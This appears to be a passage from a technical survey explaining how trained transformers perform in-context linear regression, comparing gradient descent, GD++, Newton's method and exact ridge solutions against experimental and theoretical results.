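$$P\sum_{i=1}^n v_i\,k_i^\top q_j = \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ (\hat w_0^\top x_i - y_i)\,x_i^\top x_j\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0\\ -\Delta w^\top x_j\end{pmatrix},$$

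which is exactly the required change of target. The query token receives the same treatment, so its last entry ends up as $-(\hat w_0 + \Delta w)^\top x$. Flipping the sign gives the prediction after one gradient step.

Suppose the context is $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 3)$, the query is $x = 3$, the estimate starts at zero and the step size is 0.25. The values are $(0, -2)$ and $(0, -3)$, and the keys are $(1, 0)$ and $(2, 0)$. The sum $\sum_i v_i k_i^\top$ has one non-zero entry, $-2\cdot 1 - 3\cdot 2 = -8$. Multiplying it by the query gives $-24$, and multiplying that by $\eta/n = 0.125$ gives $-3$. The prediction is 3.0. Least squares has the weight $8/5 = 1.6$ and predicts 4.8, so one step falls well short. Stacking identical layers closes the gap:

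| | Target at x = 1 | Target at x = 2 | Prediction at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| After layer 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.0 |
| After layer 2 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 4.125 |
| After layer 3 | 0.484 | −0.031 | 4.547 |
| Least squares | 0.4 | −0.2 | 4.8 |

Each layer removes 62.5% of the remaining distance to the least-squares weight. The sum has to leave out the query token. In the first layer this makes no difference, because a query token with a zero target has a value of zero. From the second layer on, the query's last entry holds a provisional prediction, which would otherwise count as another example.

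Other matrices produce the same output. The output depends only on the products $PW_V$ and $W_K^\top W_Q$, and doubling one product while halving the other doesn't change it. Any comparison with trained weights has to account for this.

### A longer route with standard parts

Akyürek and colleagues proved a related result (their Theorem 1) for transformers with softmax attention, feed-forward networks and separate tokens for $x$ and $y$. Such a transformer can take one gradient step on the ridge-penalized loss for a single example, using a constant number of layers and a token size proportional to $d$.

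The proof chains nine operations, one per layer. The network copies $x_1$ to the position of $y_1$, computes $w^\top x_1$, subtracts $y_1$ and multiplies the error by $x_1$. It then writes $w$ into the token, adds the penalty term, forms the updated weights $w'$, copies them to the next position and multiplies them by $x_2$. A feed-forward network applies only fixed matrices and a fixed function, the GELU, so it has no built-in way to multiply two numbers that both depend on the input. It can approximate the product because the GELU is nearly quadratic around zero, which makes $\mathrm{GELU}(a+b) - \mathrm{GELU}(a) - \mathrm{GELU}(b)$ almost proportional to $ab$ when $a$ and $b$ are small.

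A pass through $n$ examples takes on the order of $n$ layers. At nine layers per example, the 40-pair contexts in the same paper's experiments would need about 360 layers, but the trained networks had at most 16. Akyürek and colleagues present the theorem as an upper bound on what a transformer needs. It shows that a standard transformer architecture can implement gradient descent, but it does not plausibly describe what those networks had learned.

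The two constructions also differ in what their tokens contain. Akyürek and colleagues' network writes the weight vector into its activations, so researchers could look for it there with a probe. In von Oswald and colleagues' network, the tokens never contain the weight vector itself, only its effects on the targets.

### One trained layer

Von Oswald and colleagues trained single linear self-attention layers on noiseless regression problems with ten input dimensions and ten examples. They generated new tasks at every training step, drawing inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and weight vectors from a standard Gaussian, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds. For comparison, they built a second layer from the matrices above and searched for the step size with the lowest loss on 10,000 tasks.

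The trained layer and the gradient step reached the same loss, about 0.2. This is a poor result in absolute terms, since least squares would make no error on these problems. For uniform inputs, the best single gradient step only cuts the squared error to 49.5% of what one gets by always predicting zero. (The figure of 0.2 doesn't quite fit the stated set-up, in which the best step has a mean squared error of 1.65. Inputs between −0.5 and 0.5 and a loss with a factor of one half would give 0.21.)

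Several further comparisons went beyond the loss:

- The derivative of a prediction with respect to the query is the weight vector that the layer has implicitly learned from the context. The cosine similarity between the trained layer's vector and that of the gradient step was almost 1, and the distance between them was close to zero.
- After correcting for scale, the authors averaged the trained and the constructed weight products. The averaged layer had the same loss as both originals. The trained matrices also look like the constructed ones when plotted, with a nearly constant diagonal and almost nothing elsewhere.
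- When the authors widened the range of the inputs or scaled up the weight vectors, the losses of the trained layer and the gradient step rose together. Both deteriorate quickly on larger inputs, where the step size overshoots. The two also behaved almost identically on normal, exponential and Laplace inputs.
- Applying the trained layer repeatedly made its predictions diverge, as did repeating the gradient step. With every update scaled down to 0.75 of its size, both lowered the loss steadily for 50 steps.

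The matching weights are much stronger evidence about the layer's procedure than a comparison of predictions. The tests on other inputs add little, since two layers with the same weights must produce the same output for every input.

A single linear layer has few alternatives, however. Write out its prediction for arbitrary matrices and drop the terms that stay the same when $w$ changes sign, which can only add error here. What remains is always of the form $x^\top B X^\top y$ for some fixed matrix $B$, and this is one step of preconditioned gradient descent from zero. With inputs that treat all directions alike, the best $B$ is a multiple of the identity. Training therefore only had to find the right scale and remove the useless terms. The experiment shows that it does so, but not that training prefers gradient descent to some other algorithm, because this layer could not have run another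 one. (Proofs that training reaches this solution come in a later section.)

### Deeper models and GD++

With more layers there is room for other algorithms, and trained models use it. A network with $K$ linear layers generally outperforms $K$ steps of plain gradient descent, even with tuned step sizes. Von Oswald and colleagues traced the advantage to a second change in each layer. Besides the targets, the trained layers also change the inputs:

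$$x_j \leftarrow (I - \gamma S)\,x_j, \qquad S = X^\top X$$

They call gradient descent with this extra change GD++. It only requires adding a small identity block to the top left of $W_V$ and a block $-\gamma I$ to the top left of $P$, so one attention head can still compute a layer's full update.

The change helps because it brings the eigenvalues of $S$ closer together. Gradient descent is slow when they differ widely, since a step size small enough for the largest is far too small for the smallest. Under GD++ an eigenvalue $s$ becomes $s(1 - \gamma s)^2$, which shrinks large eigenvalues much more than small ones. In the paper's experiments with 25 examples per context, eigenvalues ranged from 0.097 to 7.712 across 10,000 tasks, and a trained two-layer model had $\gamma = 0.099$. With this $\gamma$, the smallest eigenvalue falls only to 0.095, while the largest falls to 0.43. Eigenvalues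 that started near 3.4 are now the largest, at up to 1.50. The ratio of largest to smallest therefore falls from about 80 to at most 16, so the next layer can take a much more effective step.

The benefit is sensitive to $\gamma$. If $\gamma s$ gets close to 1, the corresponding direction almost vanishes from the transformed inputs, and later layers can't extract information about it. In the paper's analysis, the ratio grows rapidly once $\gamma$ exceeds about 0.1, just above the trained value.

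A two-layer model that applied the same layer twice matched GD++ most closely. GD++ with one tuned step size and one tuned $\gamma$ had the same loss as this model and aligned with it almost perfectly. As before, averaging the weights did no harm. The model resembled plain gradient descent early in training and GD++ only later.

A five-layer model with separate weights in each layer needed a separate step size and $\gamma$ for every layer, ten parameters in all. Its predictions then also agreed closely with those of GD++, at a loss near zero. But averaging the weights raised the loss, except for some seeds. Von Oswald and colleagues attribute this to the many ways the scales of different layers can offset each other, which their simple correction doesn't handle. The predictions of a twelve-layer model with feed-forward networks and four heads per layer also resembled those of GD++.

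For these deeper models, the evidence again comes mostly from comparing outputs, and any two predictors with near-zero loss would give nearly the same outputs on the training distribution. Tests on other inputs are more informative here than for a single layer, and the match got worse for the deeper models far from the training range. Clipping token values to between −10 and 10 in both the transformers and GD++ also limits how much the two losses can differ on large inputs.

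It is also risky to infer how many gradient descent steps a transformer takes by comparing its error with that of gradient descent. In *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026), a small transformer with masked linear attention had an average squared error of 0.000058, comparable to four steps of gradient descent with a well-chosen step size. But the network appears too simple to run four steps by the known construction.

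*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) proves that, with suitable settings, GD++ converges at the rate of Newton's method, which is faster than ordinary gradient descent. This makes the gradient descent account harder to distinguish from its main rival, the subject of the next section. *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) shows that GD++ is essentially among the critical points of the training loss for multi-layer linear transformers, which gives some theoretical reason to expect trained models to implement it.

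### Softmax attention and separate tokens

The construction departs from ordinary transformers in two ways, and von Oswald and colleagues examined both. The first is the missing softmax. A single softmax head could not match a gradient step in their experiments. For small scores $a$, the exponential in the softmax is roughly $1 + a$. The $a$ is what linear attention would use, and the 1 adds an unwanted offset. A second head can cancel the offset by subtraction:

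$$\big(1 + x_i^\top A_1 x_j\big) - \big(1 + x_i^\top A_2 x_j\big) = x_i^\top (A_1 - A_2)\,x_j$$

Trained two-headed layers do approximately this. The off-diagonal entries of the two heads' matrices are nearly equal and opposite, so the combined matrix is close to diagonal. Two heads brought the loss and the alignment much closer to gradient descent, but the layer still fell short. Layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each token, worsened the match.

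The second departure is the token layout, which puts $x$ and $y$ in the same token. In language, and in most regression experiments, they arrive as separate tokens. One attention layer can provably copy each $y$ into the token of its $x$, after which the construction applies. A two-layer model trained on separate tokens reached the loss of one gradient step, not two, and took about ten times as long to train. Just before the loss fell, the first layer's output became sensitive to the neighbouring token, as expected if that layer had learned to copy. This only worked when the first layer used softmax.

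Von Oswald and colleagues studied small models and noiseless data. They left noise and regularization, which distinguish ridge regression from least squares, to future work. They expect their findings to explain "a limited part of a complex process", and write that gradient descent may be one of many mechanisms behind in-context learning.

### Next-token prediction and mesa-optimizers

These experiments trained models explicitly for regression, so in-context learning was the only way to lower the loss. Language models are instead trained to predict the next token. *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues, 2023) moved closer to that setting. Each training sequence follows a dynamical system in which the next state is a fixed matrix times the current one, plus noise, and every sequence has its own random matrix. To predict the next state,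 a model has to estimate the matrix from earlier pairs of neighbouring states, which is again linear regression.

When the states were already paired in the tokens, one linear layer learned a single gradient step almost exactly, including its starting estimate. (*On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to such a step if the initial states satisfy a certain condition.) Deeper models are more complicated because under a causal mask each token can attend to a different number of examples, and simply stacking gradient steps gives a biased and slower algorithm. The paper describes an alternative in which most layers transform the inputs, gradually approximating $(S + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} I)^{-1}$ times the current state, where $1/\lambda$ is a ridge penalty. One gradient step on the result then gives the ridge solution.

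The paper compresses trained six-layer linear models from 3,200 parameters per head to 16 with almost no loss, but acknowledges that the resulting formula is hard to connect exactly to its theory. Standard seven-layer softmax transformers had nearly the same error at every context length as seven steps of the theoretical algorithm, which was tuned for low error and not to resemble the transformers. Replacing individual softmax layers with linear ones trained to imitate them made little difference from the second layer on when the states had enough dimensions. The softmax may therefore be less of an obstacle than the single-layer results suggest.

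The paper's best evidence is a mistake that a model trained on dynamical systems makes when given ordinary regression examples in the order $x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2$. A network that pairs every token with its successor will learn from the correct pair $(x_1, y_1)$ but also from the meaningless pair $(y_1, x_2)$. The model's error first rose and then fell, and it stayed above the error of proper regression. Least squares on the same overlapping pairs produced a similar curve. A generic claim that the model learns well from context would not have predicted this error.

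The paper also links its algorithm to the Bayesian account, but it goes too far in calling the result the most probable estimate "under the correct Bayesian prior". Ridge regression assumes a Gaussian prior over matrices, whereas the training matrices were all orthogonal, and a Bayes-optimal predictor would use that fact.

Both papers call the trained network a mesa-optimizer, a term Hubinger and colleagues introduced in 2019 for a learned model that is itself an optimizer. Ordinary training is the base optimizer, and the gradient descent inside the network is the mesa-optimizer, which nobody programmed into the architecture.

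Whether a linear attention layer counts as an optimizer depends on how strictly one defines the term. Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires a search for options that score well on an objective represented explicitly in the system. A linear attention layer has no separate objective of this kind. The formula for the gradient of squared error is built into its weights, so minimising absolute error would require a different layer. The layer performs gradient descent on one particular loss and is not a general-purpose optimizer. That loss measures only how well a linear model fits the examples, so the result shows that training can produce a learning algorithm but provides little evidence about whether it would produce goals concerning the outside world.

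If transformers use many layers to approximate ridge regression, a layer that solves it directly should help. The paper introduces such a layer, the mesa-layer, which computes the ridge solution for its keys and values in a single step. One softmax layer followed by one mesa-layer outperformed the seven-layer transformers on the paper's synthetic tasks. *MesaNet* (2025) trains language models that use a later version of the layer, alongside standard transformers.

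### Non-linear targets

Gradient descent on a linear model can't explain how transformers learn curves from examples. One remedy is to put a feed-forward network before the attention layer, so that the gradient step fits a linear model to transformed inputs $m(x)$. Von Oswald and colleagues tested this on sine waves of varying height and phase, with ten points per context. For comparison, they trained a feed-forward network to do well after one gradient step on its output layer. The trained transformer closely matched this network both before and after the step.

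Cheng, Chen and Sra (2023), in *Transformers Implement Functional Gradient Descent to Learn Non-Linear Functions In Context*, put the non-linearity in the attention itself. They replace the inner product of two inputs with a kernel $\mathcal K(x, x')$, a function that measures how similar the inputs are. Each layer then updates a whole function $f$ instead of a weight vector:

$$f_{\ell+1}(x) = f_\ell(x) + r_\ell\sum_{i=1}^n \big(y_i - f_\ell(x_i)\big)\,\mathcal K(x, x_i)$$

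The remaining error at each example corrects the prediction at other inputs in proportion to their similarity to that example. If the kernel is the inner product, this is the linear construction. Softmax attention corresponds to an exponential kernel, except that softmax also divides the weights so that they sum to one.

Cheng and colleagues also proved that if the outputs come from a Gaussian process and the attention uses the same kernel as that process, the procedure's prediction converges to the Bayes-optimal one as the number of layers grows. In experiments with linear, ReLU and exponential attention, the attention that matched the data generally had the lowest error.

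Softmax attention was a partial exception. On data from the exponential kernel, three-layer softmax models did better than three-layer exponential models once the context had six or more examples. With six examples and at least five layers, exponential attention was the most accurate. The paper conjectures that softmax attention makes faster progress per layer but uses the examples less efficiently. A theorem about infinitely many layers does not determine which attention works best in a three-layer network, because that network stops long before the procedure converges.

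## Rival algorithms: Newton's method, exact solutions and changes with depth

Fu and colleagues found that on noiseless regression in 20 dimensions, plain gradient descent needs hundreds of steps to get as close to least squares as a trained 12-layer transformer does. If each layer took one step of gradient descent, the transformer would take only 12. They argue that it has learned something closer to a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the loss (here the matrix $S = X^\top X$) as well as its gradient. Their main candidate is iterative Newton's method.

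### A prediction from every layer

A transformer normally predicts only after its last layer, by applying a linear read-out to the query's token. To see how the prediction develops, Fu and colleagues froze a trained network with 12 layers and eight heads per layer, then trained a new read-out for each layer. This gave them a prediction from each layer to compare with the successive steps of known algorithms. The contexts contained up to 40 examples.

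They measured similarity in two ways. For similarity of errors, they listed the errors that two predictors make along a sequence and took the cosine similarity of the lists. For similarity of implied weights, they held a context fixed, collected a predictor's answers to many queries, fitted a weight vector to those answers and compared the directions of the vectors. They then looked for the number of steps at which each algorithm best matched each layer. By similarity of errors, the best matches are:

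| Layer | Newton iterations | Gradient descent steps | Conjugate gradient steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 5 | 50 | 2 |
| 5 | 8 | 50 | 4 |
| 6 | 10 | 50 | 7 |
| 7 | 14 | 200–250 | 12–18 |
| 8 | 16–19 | 400–1,000 | 24–34 |
| 9 | 20 | 900 or more | 37 or more |

(The gradient descent comparison jumps from 1 step to 50 and continues in fifties, so its early entries are rough. Conjugate gradient is a classical method that chooses each new direction so as not to undo earlier progress.)

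The number of Newton iterations that best matches a layer's predictions rises from 2 at layer 3 to 20 at layer 9, or three per layer. Gradient descent needs far more steps to match the transformer, at least 150 for layer 7 alone. Fu and colleagues describe the growth in gradient descent steps as exponential and conclude that the transformer converges at about the same rate as Newton's method. The predictions change little after layer 9 because they have almost reached the least-squares solution. Deep networks don't always improve from layer to layer. In a ten-layer LSTM, a read-out from the first layer was as accurate as the whole network.

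The linear trend for Newton's method and the exponential trend for gradient descent are the same finding. Along any eigenvector of $S$, a Newton iteration squares the remaining error, and so does doubling the number of gradient steps. Anything that matches a linearly growing number of Newton iterations will therefore match an exponentially growing number of gradient steps.

The similarity scores are weak evidence for Newton's method over gradient descent. At layer 9, the errors have a similarity of 0.993 with Newton's method and 0.986 with gradient descent, but the order reverses for implied weights, with 0.973 for Newton's method and 0.978 for gradient descent. Error similarity is also high between predictors that have barely started to learn, because they all predict something near zero and so make nearly the same errors. Layer 1, for example, has an error similarity of 0.92 with one Newton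 iteration, although its implied weights have a similarity of about zero.

The case for Newton's method thus depends on the step counts, which are not very precise either. For layer 8, the error similarity is 0.982 at both 400 and 1,000 gradient steps.

### Uneven inputs and powers of the input matrix

Gradient descent slows down badly when the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others. In a second experiment, Fu and colleagues gave half the directions a variance of 100 and the other half a variance of 1, so the covariance matrix had a condition number (the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue) of 100. The transformer matched about 21 Newton iterations, as before, while gradient descent took 2,000 steps to converge.

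They drew new directions for every sequence. This matters because if the covariance never changed, training could store its inverse in the network's weights, and the problem would be easy for gradient descent preconditioned with that inverse. Bordelon, Letey and Pehlevan (2025), in *Theory of Scaling Laws for In-Context Regression*, analyze both cases for linear attention. With a fixed covariance and very long contexts, a single layer can reach zero error and further layers add nothing, but the solution breaks down if the covariance changes at test time. With randomly rotated covariances, more depth helps at any context length.

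Powers of $S$ explain the gap between 21 and 2,000. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches

$$\hat w_t = \eta \sum_{j=0}^{t-1} (I - \eta S)^j X^\top y$$

after $t$ steps. It replaces the inverse of $S$ with a polynomial whose highest power is $t-1$. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue $s$, this polynomial has to come close to $1/s$, and the wider the range of eigenvalues, the higher the powers it needs. Each gradient step adds only one power. Newton's update contains the product $A_k S A_k$, which multiplies the current guess by itself, so the highest power goes from 1 to 3, 7, 15 and so on. Twelve gradient steps get to the 11th power of $S$, and twelve Newton iterations get to the 8,191st.

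### One iteration per layer or three

A transformer can do this kind of repeated squaring. Fu and colleagues prove that $k+8$ layers are enough for $k$ Newton iterations: three to set up the first guess, one for each iteration and five to read out the prediction. The network never stores the matrix $A_k$ in one place. Instead, the token of example $i$ holds $x_i$ and the product $A_k x_i$, and an attention layer computes

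$$\sum_i A_k x_i\,(A_k x_i)^\top x_j = A_k S A_k x_j,$$

which is the difficult part of the update. The rest is addition. Tokens therefore need a size proportional to $d$, not $d^2$. This fits an experiment on 20-dimensional problems, in which networks with token sizes of 32 and 64 could reproduce least squares and smaller ones could not. A full $20 \times 20$ matrix has 400 entries.

However, the construction is slower than the trained network. It would need 29 layers for 21 iterations, while the trained network has 12 layers. It also uses ReLU attention without a causal mask, while the trained network uses softmax attention with one. The number of layers per Newton iteration also varies between constructions. Fu and colleagues count 13 in an earlier construction for looped transformers, which apply the same block of layers repeatedly. Giannou, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can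 Transformers Emulate In-context Newton's Method?*, need two layers of linear attention per iteration.

The conjugate gradient column suggests that the apparent three iterations per layer may be a single Newton-like iteration. After $t$ steps, conjugate gradient has the lowest squared error on the context that any linear combination of $X^\top y, SX^\top y, \dots, S^{t-1}X^\top y$ can achieve, so its step count roughly measures how high a power of $S$ a prediction needs. From layer 3 to layer 7, the counts are 1, 2, 4, 7 and about 15. They roughly double with each layer, which one Newton-like iteration per layer could explain.

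Newton's method itself needs more iterations to get equally far because it starts from a very small guess. In directions with small eigenvalues, its early iterations do little more than double that guess. A trained layer can set the scale directly. (The conjugate gradient matches for layers 8 and 9 are less reliable. In exact arithmetic the method solves a 20-dimensional problem in at most 20 steps, so longer runs probably reflect rounding errors.)

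BFGS fits about as well as Newton's method. It builds an estimate of the inverse Hessian from changes in the gradient between steps, and layers 6 to 11 progress in line with it. Fu and colleagues therefore claim only that transformers approximate some second-order method, not that they run Newton's method specifically.

### A gradient method with the same rate

*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* proposes GD++ as an explanation. GD++ is a variant of gradient descent in which each layer also replaces every input $x$ with $(I - \gamma S)x$. Known lower bounds show that methods using only gradients cannot match Newton's rate, but these bounds don't apply to GD++ because it also changes the data.

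The proof in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* uses all layers but the last to even out the inputs, and the last to take one gradient step. If $\gamma$ is one third of the inverse of the largest eigenvalue, each layer changes the condition number $\kappa$ of $S$ to

$$\kappa' = \frac{4}{9}\,\kappa\,\Big(1 - \frac{1}{3\kappa}\Big)^{-2}.$$

Starting from $\kappa = 100$, this gives 44.7, 20.2, 9.3, 4.4, 2.3, 1.4, 1.07 and 1.003. While $\kappa$ is large, each layer cuts it by a factor of about 9/4, so the number of layers needed grows only with $\log \kappa$. When $\kappa$ is near 1, each layer roughly squares $\kappa - 1$, as Newton's method does with its error. Once all the eigenvalues are equal, a single gradient step of the right size gives the least-squares solution.

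Trained models also improve quickly with depth. On noiseless problems with ten dimensions and 20 examples, the error of models restricted to GD++ was 1.77 with one layer, 0.019 with three, about $10^{-7}$ with five and $3 \times 10^{-12}$ with seven. Linear transformers with unrestricted weights had no clear advantage over these models at four or more layers.

Fu and colleagues accept this result and count it as support for their own claim, because GD++ implicitly approximates the inverse and reaches a second-order rate. The remaining disagreement is mostly about what to call the method.

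Lutz, Gangrade and colleagues (2025) argue for Newton's method in *Linear Transformers Implicitly Discover Unified Numerical Algorithms*. They trained linear transformers to fill in the missing block of a low-rank matrix, a problem that includes regression as a special case. They then simplified the trained weights until only three numbers remained in each layer. The resulting rule was the same as GD++, and it reproduced the network's activations at every layer with an average squared difference below 0.0006.

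Lutz and colleagues object to the name "gradient descent" because the network only transforms data and wasn't trained to estimate a weight vector. They also point out that the rule mainly evens out the singular values of the data, much as Newton's method does. But their proof of a second-order rate uses smaller step sizes than the trained networks did. Relative to the size of the data, the two step sizes are 1/3 and 1 in the proof and about 1 and 1.9 in the networks. Still, a rule extracted from the weights is much better evidence of the algorithm than a matching step count, at least for linear attention.

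Some theoretical work seems to favour ordinary gradient descent, but it studies models that can do little else. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?*, prove that the best looped linear transformer performs several steps of preconditioned gradient descent. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) tightens their analysis to show that looping outperforms a single pass. In Bordelon and colleagues' simplified model, $L$ layers trained on isotropic data do as well as $L$ gradient steps with the best step size. But the layers in Gatmiry and colleagues' model and in Bordelon and colleagues' can't change the inputs, so neither model can implement GD++.

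The method that training finds also depends on the tasks. In another experiment, *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* varied the standard deviation of the noise between 0 and 5 from one sequence to the next, and measured how far each model's error exceeded that of ridge regression with the true noise level. The excess was 0.344 for seven-layer GD++ models, about the same as for ridge regression with one fixed penalty (0.365). It was only 0.047 for models with unrestricted weights, slightly less than for a tuned version of ridge regression that estimates the noise from the context (0.049). According to the paper, the extra weights let a layer shrink its predictions and take smaller steps when the context is noisy.

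### Exact solutions

A transformer could also compute the solution directly. The obstacle is the matrix inverse, and Akyürek and colleagues get around it with the Sherman–Morrison formula. Let $R$ be the ridge penalty times the identity, plus $x_i x_i^\top$ for every example so far. A new example with input $x$ changes the inverse to

$$(R + xx^\top)^{-1} = R^{-1} - \frac{R^{-1}x\,x^\top R^{-1}}{1 + x^\top R^{-1}x}.$$

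In one-dimensional ridge regression with a penalty of 0.25 and inputs 1 and 2, the inverse starts at $1/0.25 = 4$. It falls to $1/(0.25 + 1) = 0.8$ after the first input and to $1/(0.25 + 1 + 4) \approx 0.19$ after the second. The Sherman–Morrison formula, which makes these updates, divides only by a single number each time. A transformer can do this division with layer normalization, which divides a token's entries by their spread.

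Akyürek and colleagues prove that a transformer can make one such update with a constant number of layers and a token size proportional to $d^2$. This construction has two problems as a description of trained networks. It handles one example at a time, like their gradient descent construction, so it needs more layers than the trained networks had. It also needs more memory than they used. The trained networks' predictions came close to ridge regression with token sizes of 16 for eight dimensions and 32 for sixteen, where $d^2$ is 64 and 256, respectively.

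Halfway through its layers, a network that worked this way would have the exact solution for half of the examples, whereas one using Newton's method would have a rough solution for all of them.

With a single input variable, the exact solution is much easier. Hagiwara (2026), in *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task using transformer*, gives a two-layer linear-attention network for fitting a straight line. The least-squares prediction at $u$ is

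$$\bar y + \frac{C}{V}(u - \bar x),$$

where $V$ is the variance of the example inputs and $C$ is their covariance with the outputs. The first layer subtracts the means $\bar x$ and $\bar y$. The second writes $V$ and $-V$ into each token, next to much smaller entries that contain $C$ times the centred input. The two large entries determine the token's spread almost entirely, so layer normalization divides the small entries by $V$.

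Hagiwara reports that a trained network used this solution when its targets were the least-squares predictions and training penalized the absolute values of the weights. This explains why the small network in the previous section had low error even though it seemed too simple to run four gradient steps. The method doesn't extend directly to 20 dimensions, where the inverse is no longer a single division.

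### Separate networks of different depths

Akyürek and colleagues trained separate networks with 1 to 16 layers to study the effect of depth. The problems had eight dimensions and no noise, and the comparison covered contexts with fewer than eight examples. One-layer networks were closest to a single gradient step, though not very close. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more matched least squares. The researchers saw a similar shift when they varied the token size on 16-dimensional problems.

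They describe these as algorithmic phases. The ridge phase can't be a Bayesian response to noise, since there was none. More likely, the shallower networks run an iterative method that has not yet converged. Stopping such a method early can give results much like those of ridge regression, as fifteen gradient steps did in the earlier example.

The comparison included a single gradient step and one pass of stochastic gradient descent, but not several full gradient steps or a few Newton iterations. The three phases could therefore be one method at three stages of completion.

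### What the speed of progress can identify

The speed of progress across layers is good evidence against plain gradient descent with one step per layer, which gains only one power of $S$ with each step. But this speed can't distinguish Newton's method from BFGS or GD++, because all three speed up in much the same way.

Reading out every layer gives information that the final error lacks. In the version of GD++ used in the convergence proof, only the last layer uses the outputs $y$. Its final error would be excellent, but the query's token would contain nothing about $y$ before that layer, so an earlier read-out could do no better than predict zero. Fu and colleagues saw steady improvement from layer 3 on, so their network doesn't work this way. A comparison of separately trained networks, such as Akyürek and colleagues', could not have ruled this out.

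Both approaches assume that the network runs a recognisable numerical algorithm. Liu, Grogan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models*, argue that ordinary transformers don't. They trained softmax transformers with up to 64 layers on problems with five dimensions and 20 examples. At first the error fell faster with depth than it does with gradient descent steps, as Fu and colleagues' results would suggest. But the improvement then nearly stopped, and networks with 32 and 64 layers had almost the same squared error. The best network reached about $10^{-8}$, while gradient descent reaches an error almost a million times smaller.

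Liu and colleagues trace the problem to multiplication, which all these algorithms need. They prove that a single-head softmax attention layer cannot square its inputs exactly. Eight-layer transformers that they trained only to multiply pairs of numbers still had a squared error of about $10^{-6}$.

The stalled error is weak evidence by itself, because a network with an error of $10^{-8}$ has almost nothing left to gain from training. Fu and colleagues suggest the same reason for the slow progress of their last few layers. Liu and colleagues found stronger evidence when they made the regression targets ten times larger. The squared error of a 12-layer transformer rose by a factor of $10^8$, whereas gradient descent, Newton's method and GD++ would all have scaled their predictions by ten, raising their squared error by a factor of 100.

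## Does training find the algorithms that theory constructs?

The constructions for gradient descent, Newton's method and exact ridge regression prove that a transformer with suitable weights can run these algorithms. A trained transformer will run one of them only if such weights also minimize the training loss, or nearly so, and training reaches them from its starting point. The constructions don't establish either condition. In Dalal and colleagues' task with shuffled symbols, for example, training did not find a solution that is easy to write down.

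For a single layer of linear attention, theorists have proved that weights implementing a regression algorithm exist, that these weights minimize the training loss, and that training can reach them. For deeper networks, they have many proofs that such weights exist but only partial results on the other two points.

### Constructions for a whole toolkit

*Transformers as Statisticians* (Bai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) gives some of the broadest existence results, constructing transformers that perform least squares, ridge regression, logistic regression and the Lasso (least squares with a penalty on the absolute values of the weights). The main component is a network with $L+1$ layers that approximates $L$ steps of gradient descent on any loss in a broad class of smooth convex functions. Each layer processes the whole context at once, so the depth doesn't grow with the number of examples,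 whereas in Akyürek and colleagues' construction it does. The approximation error grows only linearly with the number of steps.

Some of these networks also select between algorithms. One network sets a ridge penalty by splitting the context in two, fitting ridge regression with several penalties on the first part, and selecting the penalty whose fit best predicts the second part. Another computes summary statistics of the context to determine whether the task is regression or classification.

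Bai and colleagues chose all these weights by hand, for transformers with ReLU attention instead of softmax. They also proved that a moderate number of training sequences (polynomial in the size of the problem) is enough to learn the procedures. This statistical guarantee covers how well a network that fits its training sequences will do on new ones, but it doesn't establish that gradient-based training finds such a fit.

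Bai and colleagues trained a transformer on regression problems whose noise had a standard deviation of either 0.1 or 0.5, with no label to indicate which. After 20 examples, its error was close to that of the correct ridge regression at both noise levels. No single ridge penalty does as well on both. The transformer could have achieved this by comparing penalties on held-out examples, as the theoretical construction does, but the Bayes-optimal predictor for this mixture behaves in much the same way. It averages the two ridge predictions, weighting each by the posterior probability of its noise level, and one of the weights approaches 1 as examples accumulate. The experiment therefore shows that training found a good predictor, but it doesn't establish that the predictor uses the constructed algorithm.

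### The best single layer

For one layer of linear attention, we can work out the best weights almost completely. If each context token contains both an input and its output, the useful part of the layer's prediction is $x^\top B X^\top y$ for some fixed matrix $B$, as the section on gradient descent showed. The layer in effect estimates $w$ as $B X^\top y$, and training determines $B$.

Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma (2023), in *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner*, begin by rewriting the loss. For standard Gaussian inputs, it equals a constant plus

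$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|B X^\top y - \hat w_{\text{ridge}}\big\|^2,$$

where the ridge penalty is the Bayes-optimal one. Training thus pulls the layer towards ridge regression. The layer can't get there, because ridge regression requires the inverse of a matrix that changes with every context, and $B$ is the same for all of them.

The best $B$ follows from symmetry. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

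$$B\;\mathbb{E}\big[X^\top y\, y^\top X\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[\hat w_{\text{ridge}}\, y^\top X\big].$$

If we rotate all the inputs, the distribution of the data stays the same, so neither expectation can favour any direction. Both must therefore be multiples of the identity matrix, and so must $B$. Writing it as $(\eta/n) I$ turns the estimate into $(\eta/n) X^\top y$, which is one step of gradient descent from zero. (Mahankali and colleagues' own proof takes a slightly different route. They show that the loss has the same gradient everywhere as the squared distance to a gradient step.)

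Only the step size remains. Without noise, $y = Xw$ and the estimate is $(\eta/n) S w$, with $S = X^\top X$ as before. For Gaussian inputs with unit variance, the average of $S$ is $nI$ and the average of $S^2$ is $n(n+d+1)I$. With a prior variance of 1, the expected error is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,\Big\|w - \frac{\eta}{n} S w\Big\|^2 = d\,\Big(1 - 2\eta + \eta^2\,\frac{n+d+1}{n}\Big),$$

which is smallest at

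$$\eta = \frac{n}{n+d+1}.$$

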